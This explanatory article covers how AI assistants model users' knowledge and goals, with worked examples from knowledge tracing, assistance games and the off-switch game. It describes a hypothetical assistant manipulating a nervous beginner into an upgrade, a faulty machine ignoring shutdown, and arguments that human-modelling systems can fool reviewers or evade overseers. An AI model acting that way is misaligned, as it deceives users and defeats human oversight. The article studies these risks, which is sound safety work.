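# How AI assistants model a user's knowledge and intentions, and what else that ability can be used for

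## What it means for an AI to model its user

A user model is a system's estimate of a particular person's knowledge, beliefs, goals and traits, which the system uses to choose what to say or do. Designers of tutoring software have built user models by hand for about three decades. The large language models behind today's AI assistants, which learn to continue text from enormous quantities of human writing, appear to form something similar without anyone designing it. A good estimate lets an assistant explain things at the right level and do what the person meant. It can also help the assistant persuade or manipulate that person, so people disagree about how much AI systems should model their users, if at all.

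Two people might ask an assistant "Why does my code run slowly?" about the same program, which checks each of 100,000 customer names against a second list of the same length. The first says she began learning Python a month ago and suspects her laptop is too old. A good assistant would tell her that the laptop is fine and explain that the program reads through the second list from the top for every name, which can add up to billions of comparisons. It would also show her the one line to change so that the program keeps the names in a "set", a structure that finds a name without reading through all the others. The second person says he has profiled the program (measured where it spends its time) and found that the name check takes nearly all of it. He needs only one sentence saying that lookup in a list takes linear time and that he should use a set.

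If the two answers were swapped, both would fail. He would have to search through a lesson for the one word he wanted. She would get a sentence she couldn't use, and might start shopping for a laptop as a result.

The facts about the program are the same in both cases, but the assistant had to guess what each user knew and wanted. It guessed that she didn't know how a list lookup works (she never said so), was mistaken about the cause of the problem, and probably wanted to understand it as well as fix it. It guessed that the word "linear" would be enough for him and that he wanted a fix without a lesson. Any of these guesses could be wrong, because experts sometimes ask beginners' questions on purpose and some beginners paste in vocabulary they don't understand.

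### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Such guesses depend on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict what they will do. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, traces the term to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. People rely on theory of mind whenever they talk. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that speakers fit their words to what they believe their listeners know, which lets them convey more than the words literally mean.

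The classic way to test whether someone can model another person's beliefs is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out when children grasp that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, a child watches a doll named Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally could have seen. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran this version in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, though most children under four do not.

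The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally.

Deceiving someone takes the same ability. Keller and Eisenmann cite Wimmer and Perner's observation that a deceiver has to treat the other person's wrong belief as a step in their own plan. A child who can't see that Sally might be mistaken can't try to mislead her. The worry that understanding people and misleading them draw on the same skill therefore long predates chatbots.

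Asking where Sally will look tests the ability to predict what another person will do, which researchers call literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt your behavior to what the other person thinks. Someone could predict that Sally will search the basket and still not think to tell her that the marble has moved. The slow-code question requires functional theory of mind. It is also harder because an assistant often has only two sentences from a stranger to work with, while the story tells the reader everything Sally saw.

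### What there is to estimate

The slow-code example combined several kinds of estimate, which change at different speeds and go wrong in different ways. Knowledge is what a person knows or can do, such as reading a Python loop. Beliefs are what the person thinks is true, including things that aren't, like the theory about the laptop. Goals are what the person wants, and they can differ between people who ask the same question. A student may want to pass the course, while an engineer wants to cut a server bill. An emotional state such as frustration may last an evening, while stable traits last for years. *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025), a scheme for describing users to software designers, uses "personality" only for stable internal characteristics and puts competence in a separate category.

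Distinguishing a user's temporary state from their lasting traits affects how a system responds to them later. If the beginner sends three curt messages at midnight, she may just be tired, but a system that records her as impatient will still give her clipped answers next week.

User modeling has mostly inferred preferences and traits from behavior without representing mental states, as when a store recommends what other buyers of the same item bought. Gena (2026) argues in *Mind Modeling* that this approach fails when the same behavior fits several states of mind. Her example is a robot that helps an elderly person with a daily medication routine. At the usual check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the medicine. They may believe they have already taken it, have forgotten it, be unsure, or be avoiding the subject. A system that tracks only behavior could label all of these "poor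 adherence", but a reminder that suits someone who forgot will annoy someone who is avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the robot keep all the explanations open, assign each a confidence, and ask a mild question whose answer helps to distinguish them. She offers this as a conceptual framework and reports no trial with real users, so the example shows why mental states are worth representing but not how well a machine can represent them.

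### Explicit and implicit user models

An explicit user model is one that the system stores in readable form, such as a skill estimate, a profile or a memory file. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which tutoring programs have used since the 1990s, is an example simple enough to work through by hand. For each skill, it stores the probability that the student has mastered it and updates that probability after every answer.

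Two other quantities govern the revision, and Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the standard definitions. The slip rate is the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway. The guess rate is the chance that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.4 that a student has the skill (the "prior"), a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and suppose she answers correctly. Either she has the skill and didn't slip, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or she lacks it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes the skilled route's share of the total:

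0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

If she answers wrongly, either she has the skill and slipped (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) or she lacks it and failed to guess (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48):

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) ≈ 0.08

A wrong answer is stronger evidence than a correct one because, with these settings, lucky guesses happen more often than slips. A correct answer multiplies the odds that she has the skill by 4.5, while a wrong one divides them by 8.

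The method then adds a separate learning step, since a student may learn the skill from the exercise itself. With a learning rate of 0.25 and no forgetting, an estimate of 0.75 rises to about 0.81, and one of 0.08 rises to about 0.31. The result is the prior for the next exercise. These settings are roughly realistic. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a simulated student, takes a slip rate of 0.05, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.25 from earlier work. It treats a skill as mastered at 0.7 or above and as unknown below 0.3. A tutoring program can use cutoffs like these to decide whether to set another exercise or move on.

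Teachers and researchers like the method because they can interpret each number. If the program holds a student back, a teacher can look up the estimate and see which answers produced it. But an interpretable number can still be wrong. Pradhan and colleagues warn that quite different settings can explain the same record of answers equally well. The model is also very narrow. It contains nothing about what the student believes, wants or feels, so a wrong answer given out of boredom counts the same as one given out of confusion.

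Assistants for the general public keep explicit but looser user models. ChatGPT's saved memories can include a user's name, favorite color and dietary preferences, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* The user can search the list. OpenAI says that since April 2025, ChatGPT has also compiled memories from past chats automatically in the background. The company acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated.

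Even an up-to-date, accurate record of a user may not be enough to choose the right reply. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who writes that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. A memory file can store that sentence, but the right reply depends on whether the user is worried about side effects, calmly keeping track, or thinking of stopping, which the file doesn't show. The paper's system maintains a running estimate of this hidden state alongside its memory of facts. An explicit user model can thus hold inferences as well as things the user has said outright.

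An implicit user model exists only in a neural network's internal activity during a conversation. A language model can pick up cues about the writer from vocabulary, spelling, or what the writer explains. It can do this without storing a profile, which leaves the user no record to view or delete. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that what the model infers may differ from who the user is.

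### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant can use its estimate of a person for more than explanation. Suppose the beginner with the slow program has let slip that she must show it to her new manager in the morning and is afraid of looking incompetent. The assistant could use this in several ways.

The assistant could use its model of the user to inform her. Because she has only tonight, it puts the one-line fix first and leaves the theory of data structures for later.

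The assistant could persuade the user by recommending that she spend twenty minutes learning to profile a program and telling her why: her manager may well ask how she found the fault, and she would then have an answer. She can see the recommendation and judge whether the reason is good.

Or it could manipulate her to sell subscriptions for the company behind it. It might tell her that managers make up their minds about new people in the first week. It might then say, with no grounds for thinking so, that the free version has probably missed other faults in her code, and offer her the upgrade.

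Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, and treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. On their account, someone who persuades rationally offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the other person examines them. A manipulator bypasses that examination, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. They class deception as a type of manipulation, and treat coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, as separate categories. They also hold that an attempt at manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, so checking whether a person changed their mind isn't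 enough to tell whether someone manipulated them.

Other definitions emphasize concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts an assistant's stated intent, such as helping, with a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade. It describes manipulation tailored to an individual as especially troubling.

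Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition either. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Peer pressure and a teenager's nagging for a new phone can be manipulative without any trickery. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people work on the emotions, yet few would call them manipulative. One response, which goes back to Joel Rudinow in 1978, is to accept a definition that lists alternatives. On that approach, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment. This definition is a bit untidy, but the upgrade pitch fits at least two of its alternatives.

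Manipulation is hard to judge when every statement is true. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon has to say one or the other first. The encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that a speaker can manipulate someone just by choosing which accurate information to present. A user model makes that easier. An assistant that has estimated what frightens a particular person can choose its true statements accordingly, and an outsider who reads the transcript may find nothing to object to.

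### Three views

Nguyen writes in a survey that a better theory of mind in language models could help simulate human behavior for social science, for example, but could also make deception more targeted. People disagree about how to respond. One view is that developers should advance user modeling because good help depends on it. In the formal version of this argument, a machine serves a goal that only the person knows, so it has to learn the goal from what the person does. Another view is that developers should keep models of people out of powerful systems, because a system that can predict its users may also predict what an overseer (a person or automated monitor that checks its behavior and can correct or stop it) will notice. A third view is that the ability matters less than the purpose it serves and who controls it. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help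 answer. Do language models hold a user model that actually shapes what they do, and how much does it improve their help? Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive, and how can somebody turn that knowledge against the user? Does skill at modeling users carry over to anticipating oversight? If so, can anyone keep the helpful use while preventing the harmful one?

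## The view that good help requires modeling the user

People who want developers to advance user modeling start from the fact that instructions are incomplete. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the wish ended in disaster. A vacuum robot that earns points for cleaning up dirt scores best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses both examples to show how a reasonable-sounding objective goes wrong when a machine pursues it literally.

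The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell would replace a machine's fixed objective with three principles, which he sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do. A machine built on these principles has to model its user to find out what it should do. Russell expects the uncertainty to make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

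### The assistance game

The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same score. The score for each outcome depends on a parameter, usually written θ (theta), that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each value θ might take. Whenever the person acts, the machine calculates how likely that action would be for each value of θ and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, much as Bayesian knowledge tracing does after a student's answer. It then picks the action with the highest expected score.

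The person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, without any rule requiring it, because they share the same score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The machine sees what she made and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

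Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more, and the machine initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she works as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine infers that θ is above 0.5, so it estimates θ as 0.75, the middle of that range, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the machine infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better overall by making the choice that is slightly worse on its own but shows her preference more accurately.

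### Reading actions and words together

A request often makes sense only alongside what the person is doing. Someone who puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" wants three of each, though she hasn't said so. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a program for such requests. For every goal the person might have, it computes a plan she could have in mind for herself and the assistant. It then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to take the actions it has seen and to say what she said. A language model supplies the estimate for the words, and the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is.

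The program was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person and a robot need colored keys to reach one of four gems. On average, it gave the right gem a probability of 0.74. That fell to 0.55 when it had only the person's words and 0.31 when it had only the actions, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 of a random guess. Human participants averaged 0.67. In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key, although she needs two to reach the red gem, and the program has the robot fetch both. In another, she asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. The program can't tell which gem she wants, so it picks the door that leads to both likely gems.

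The program has to leave the robot's own behavior out of the evidence. Otherwise, if the robot has stood still so far, the program could take that as a sign that the person is pursuing a goal she needs no help with. It also checks every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems but not for the range of things people ask of a chatbot.

### When to ask

Even a good estimate leaves a choice between acting on it and asking. Take a programmer who tells her coding assistant "Make this test pass." A test is a small automatic check that a program gives the expected result, and when one fails, the code is usually at fault. But she may have changed what the program is supposed to do, in which case the test is out of date. Say the assistant gives "fix the code" a probability of 0.8 and "update the outdated test" 0.2. A right guess is worth 10 to her. A wrong one is worth −20, because she has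 to discover the mistake and undo it. A question costs her 1. The expected values are:

Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Asking: 10 − 1 = 9

So the assistant should ask, even though its guess is probably right. If p is the probability of the more likely reading, acting yields 30p − 20, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 29/30, or about 0.97.

Watching her can make the question unnecessary. Suppose the assistant has seen her open the failing function and start editing it, and that people who want the code fixed do this eight times as often as people who want the test updated. The odds that she wants the code fixed rise from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, which puts the probability just above the threshold, and acting now yields about 9.1. The practical case for user modeling is that an assistant that knows more about her can interrupt her less often.

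The harm a mistake would do matters as much as its probability. If she would spot a wrong edit at once and reverse it in seconds, a wrong guess might still be worth 7 to her. Acting with a 0.8 chance of being right is then worth 9.4 on average, and asking the question wastes her time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a working method for language models. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer a candidate question and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question. A cruder method keeps asking until the assistant is sure enough of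 the user's intent, so it asks about details that make no difference to the result.

In trials with simulated users only, the method did better than a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many. The trials also showed that more reasoning doesn't by itself make a model ask questions. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked very few once its reasoning effort was set above "low". It seems to have used the extra reasoning to polish an answer to a request it might have misunderstood.

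The arithmetic is too optimistic because it assumes that an answered question leads to a good result. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, reports that people can feel better understood after answering them and accept a recommendation more readily, even when it still has unresolved problems.

### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

Advocates think the same reasoning could keep powerful machines under control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

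In the coding example, an assistant that announces "I'm going to fix the code" and waits for a yes or no can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice what it gets by going ahead, because the programmer's "no" prevents a loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine then has no reason to disable its off switch, whereas a machine that is certain of its objective does have a reason unless the person never makes a mistake.

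Because people make mistakes, whether the assistant should wait for the programmer depends on how sure it is. If she gives the wrong answer a fixed share of the time, an assistant with a confidence of 0.8 should still wait as long as that share is below a third. At a confidence of 0.99, it should wait only if the share is below about 2%. The paper uses a subtler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The paper's example of an error-prone user is a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

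A user model is meant to reduce an assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants, but the assistant's incentive to defer to her shrinks as that uncertainty does. By this reasoning, an assistant that knew its user extremely well would overrule her whenever it judged her more likely than itself to be wrong, which is awkward for the view that good help requires modeling the user. The assistant would keep deferring only if its confidence matched how well it actually knew her.

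### Assistance, autonomy and defense

The case for user modeling is also a criticism of how companies train assistants now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled, so the method can reward deception, and that rating answers one at a time discourages a model from asking questions or hedging. In an assistance game, the score depends on whether the person gets what she wanted, so fooling her doesn't raise it.

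Some advocates also want training to infer the reasons behind raters' preferences. When a rater prefers the shorter of two answers, RLHF records her preference but not her reason. She may have been in a hurry, in which case she might want a longer answer next week, or she may already know the subject, in which case a short answer would still suit her. If a system could infer the reason, its designers would have to specify less in advance.

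For a long time, assistance games looked too hard to solve outside toy problems with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the building game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> structures. When the player outlines the foundation, the assistant digs it out. When the player knocks a block off a wall that the assistant has built too high, it removes the other excess blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant should complement its user's actions rather than predict or replace them, as autocomplete tools do.

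A broader argument is that progress in user modeling favors AI that works with people over AI that works without them. A tutor's job is to change a student's understanding, which it can't do with no idea of what the student thinks. An agent graded by automatic tests can go far without modeling its user. If the grader checks only whether a programmer's test passes, the agent gets full marks whether it fixes the code or rewrites the test, and it learns nothing about which the programmer wanted. Someone who would rather see AI assist people than replace them therefore has a reason to advance user modeling ahead of other abilities.

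The view that good help requires modeling the user is only partly right. An agent that works alone for hours on a vague request needs a good idea of what its user meant, perhaps more than a chatbot does, because nobody is there to correct it. Persuaders also try to change someone's mind, so the argument is no reason to worry less about manipulation.

A more speculative argument does address hostile uses. An AI agent that buys or negotiates for someone will meet strangers, and if it can't tell what they are after, it may go on dealing with a swindler. Some advocates conjecture that better theory of mind would help the defender here more than the attacker, because recognizing hostile intent mostly requires spotting a pattern, while manipulation requires keeping up a deception over many exchanges and adapting it to the replies. They acknowledge that this still needs testing. One reason for doubt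 is that an attacker can try a thousand targets and needs to fool only one. Another is that a defender that suspects everyone is no use to honest customers. A fair test would give both sides of a simulated swindle the same improvement in theory of mind and measure whether more or fewer attempts succeed.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All these calculations rest on assumptions about how people behave, and the assumptions can be wrong. The coding example assumed the factor of eight. If this programmer always opens the code first, whatever she wants, then seeing her open it gives no information about her goal, and the right probability is still 0.8. An assistant that relies on the factor of eight will act without asking. It will expect 9.1 but get 4 on average, when asking would have yielded 9.

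*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzed methods that infer what people want from what they do. It concluded that very mild mistakes about how wants lead to behavior can produce very large errors in the inferred goal. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a machine that assumed the simulated person already knew what she liked, when she was still finding out, could leave her worse off than if she had been alone.

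A wrong assumption can also leave the person unable to correct the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. Two blocks are stacked. The person may want an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or another shape, whose next block has to go at the side. Suppose the robot gives the L a probability of 0.75, but she wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, in which case someone who wanted an L would have put the block there half the time. The probability of the other shape therefore rises only from 0.25 to 0.4, and the robot completes the L. It would also have completed the L if she had put the block on top. Whenever the other shape starts with a probability below a third, no move gets her what she wants.

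The remedy here is a better model of the person. If the robot assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it, it can infer from the block at the side that she doesn't want an L, because someone who did would have put the block on top, where it could mean nothing else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for one class of games, in which each goal has a move that identifies it. Critics worry that it will fail with people who aren't trying to signal anything. The reply is that a robot that treats moves as signals at least responds more to what the person does.

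Advocates reply more generally that the remedy for a bad user model is a better one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) supports both sides. It contains a proof that arbitrarily small mistakes about human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred goal. It also identifies conditions under which the error stays in proportion to the mistake, and in its experiments the inferences improved steadily as the model of the person did, so the worst case may be rare. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues showed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) how to solve assistance games without assuming that the person is rational. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in Minecraft, simulated players that pursued their goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real players. Simulated players that combined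 planning with imitation of five real people were much better predictors and produced the best assistants.

Another response is to stop inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes machines designed to increase a person's influence over what happens next, whatever her goals are. If that approach works in many settings, good help requires less user modeling than Russell's principles suggest.

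### Knowing a goal without serving it

A machine can infer what someone wants and do nothing about it, or use it against them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this. A robot that watches its owner every morning can learn that he wants coffee, but it wouldn't help him if it came to want coffee too. Its designers have to give it the separate objective of serving him. An assistance game includes that objective by definition, because both players receive the same score, but inference alone would never produce that shared score. The assistant that pitched an upgrade to a nervous beginner had a good estimate of what she wanted, but it was scored on sales.

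While looking for a training method that worked, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their Minecraft assistant only for its own building, not for the player's. They warn that this small change to the score could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

For language models, they propose, as future work, simulating users whose tasks the trainers have written down. A second model, which can read the task, would judge whether the assistant accomplished it, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score. This would apply only during training, because after release only the real user knows the goal.

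Uncertainty about what the person wants also does not protect against a mistake in the scoring formula itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case in which a programmer has got a sign wrong. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One machine in ten has a faulty formula that values the risky action at either 2 or 54. That machine takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because nothing it could learn about the person would make stopping score higher. The fault coincides with the harmful case 5% of the time, which loses the person 2.5 points on average, more than they can gain in all the other cases together.

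Suppose the designers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order regardless of its estimates. The person can then ask for the safe action and switch off any machine that does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the faulty machine can find a way to act that gives nobody a chance to press the button. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small piece of verified code. An assistant could still use its user model to decide what to do, but its designers wouldn't rely on that model to make it stop.

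## The view that powerful AI should not model people

Carey would keep the user model out of a machine's off switch. Some researchers would go further and, where they can, keep models of people out of the most powerful systems. People discussing this idea usually refer back to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons for caution. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong.

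Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. Their term "human model" is broader than "user model" and covers whatever a system has learned about how people judge, choose or think, whether about one person or people in general. A system that predicts which plans a committee will approve has a human model even if it never talks to anyone. Assistance games have a human model built in, and so did nearly all the practical safety research of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more effort to go into AI that could be useful without knowing much about people, though they didn't ask anyone to stop the existing work.

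They worried mainly that knowledge of people makes a system's work harder to check and its faults more dangerous. They also worried that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a being "mind crime." Another worry was that a system built to predict goal-seeking people might be slightly more likely to develop goal-seeking parts of its own.

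### Checking work made to please the checker

Suppose an AGI designs the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the AGI is safe, so they test it on data from an imaginary city and then on stranger data. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting figures and arguments. Should the city build one?

Reviewers can see only whether a design looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether this is good evidence of the design's quality depends heavily on whether the system models people. If the system models trains and traffic but not reviewers, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If the system also models what reviewers like, the design may look good because the system shaped it to appeal to them.

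Some invented numbers make the argument exact. Say the system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They pass 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so a design that passes is good half the time. Now say the system has learned that reviewers like tidy maps and confident passenger forecasts, and half of the bad designs get through. The reviewers still pass 90 good designs, but they also pass 450 bad ones:

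90 / (90 + 450) ≈ 0.17

The reviewers are no more careless than before, but their approval now raises the probability that a design is good from 10% to only 17%, instead of to 50%.

Knowing about people could also improve the designs, since a planner needs some idea of how far passengers will walk to a station. If half of all bad designs pass, about 36% of the system's designs would have to be good, up from 10%, for an approved design to again have an even chance of being good, which is possible. The argument therefore proves only that reviewers have a harder time telling good designs from bad when the system has a human model, not that such a system designs worse transit. How much this matters depends on whether a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, and it often is.

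A system that doesn't model people can still end up fooling its reviewers. If engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they favor versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider the pressure weaker than in a system that can predict its reviewers. Engineers might go through a few dozen rounds, while such a system could test every idea against its predictions as it works. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares by studying old exams. The more she does this, the weaker a high score is as evidence that she knows the subject.

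Critics pointed out that transit is an unusually convenient example, because anyone can measure journey times and reliability without asking what people think. Nobody has a measure like that for a fair law or a good life. Reviewers who can use an independent measure are harder to fool, so there is less need to keep the system from modeling people. When no such measure exists, it is hard to see how designers could tell the system what "good" means without teaching it about people.

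### What a bug could do with knowledge of people

The other main worry is that even a team with a correct theory of safe AI might make ordinary programming mistakes when implementing it. What a faulty system does will still depend on what it knows, so Kumar and Garrabrant would rather it knew about something other than people. A system meant to solve a few puzzles might go wrong and pursue puzzles without limit. The result could be terrible, but it would have no particular connection to what people fear. A system that has learned what people want could, because of a misplaced minus sign, aim at exactly what they fear.

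OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished. The model could fail in this way only because it had learned what the raters disliked.

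In some failures, a system might look for holes in its security, hide what it is doing, or talk its overseers out of stopping it. All of these are easier for a system that can predict what people will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

"Design space" here means the range of systems that engineers could build, arranged so that two systems are close if a small mistake could turn one into the other. A tutor predicts which explanation will convince a student, and a swindler predicts which lie will convince a victim. If one program can make both predictions, whether it tutors or swindles depends on which prediction it acts on, and the code that decides this might be a small part of the program.

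One commenter thought this was magical thinking, and gave the example of a police analyst who might train a simple statistical formula to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would worry that the formula was close to a program that commits the perfect crime. The example is fair, but the formula only outputs a probability, so a fault in it produces wrong probabilities. The claim about design space is more plausible for a system that already makes plans and acts on them, because it can use the same prediction in a different plan.

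Kumar and Garrabrant also mention extortion. If a system cares about people's welfare, anyone who wants something from it can threaten to harm people. Critics replied that anything with goals can be extorted, whether or not it has a bug.

Safeguards that don't rely on human models may fail at different times from those that do, which is a further reason to include some. Suppose three safeguards each work in 60% of accidents, and one working safeguard is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all rely on the same user model and fail together when it is wrong, the chance is 60%. This supports adding an off switch or a limit on side effects that works without a user model, but it doesn't require removing the user model from the rest of the system.

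### An easier line to police

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different reason for his view, which he explained in a conversation with Rohin Shah published that August. Shah was a researcher at DeepMind and later the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Garrabrant still thought that modeling people was close to manipulating them, but he was now concerned with how similar the two would look to an overseer. Someone who inspects the inside of a system has to tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking, and this is easier for some kinds of thinking than for others.

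The assistant that helped a nervous beginner with her slow program would think "she is afraid of looking incompetent tomorrow" whether it was deciding to put the fix first or deciding how to sell her an upgrade. An overseer who found that thought would learn almost nothing about which of the two the assistant was doing. A system that designs turbine blades has no need to think about what frightens the engineer, so finding such a thought there would be a reason for concern.

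Suppose an assistant thinks about its user in every conversation and manipulates one user in a thousand. An alarm that detects thinking about people would go off a thousand times for each case of manipulation. In the turbine system, the alarm should never go off, so overseers could investigate every alarm. A rule against thinking about people is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation, even though it also forbids much that is harmless.

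Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might let people tell whether a highly intelligent system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was modeling its overseers for legitimate reasons or trying to manipulate them. He said this was now his strongest reason, though it hadn't appeared in the 2019 post.

Even the easier line is hard to draw. Garrabrant wanted something like a measure of how much information a system's thinking shares with facts about people, and he said the right concept might not exist yet. A questioner asked about a system that reasons about agents in general, which might try to outwit whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found that frightening too, though less so, and he didn't know whether a very powerful system could do without such reasoning.

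### What Shah disputed and what each conceded

Shah agreed that overseers have a harder job when a system's legitimate work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that they could do it. He also disagreed with Garrabrant about what determines how much a system models people. Shah thought it depends mainly on what developers want the system to do, and much less on whether people supply the training feedback.

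His example was iterated amplification, a training method proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gets help with those from copies of a model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a better model to do what the person and the copies did together, and repeat the process with it. Shah said developers could use this method to build an excellent physics system that knew little about people. A system for sales or marketing would have to know a lot about people, however its developers trained it.

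Garrabrant replied that in methods like this, people also judge how the system reasons. Suppose a system predicts a planet's orbit. Astronomers can compare the prediction with the planet's actual position, which reveals nothing about astronomers. If they also rate the derivation, they will favor steps they can follow, and the system will learn something about what people can follow. Shah accepted this and put it more strongly than Garrabrant had. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system (he said he had made the number up) but by perhaps 1% in a sales system.

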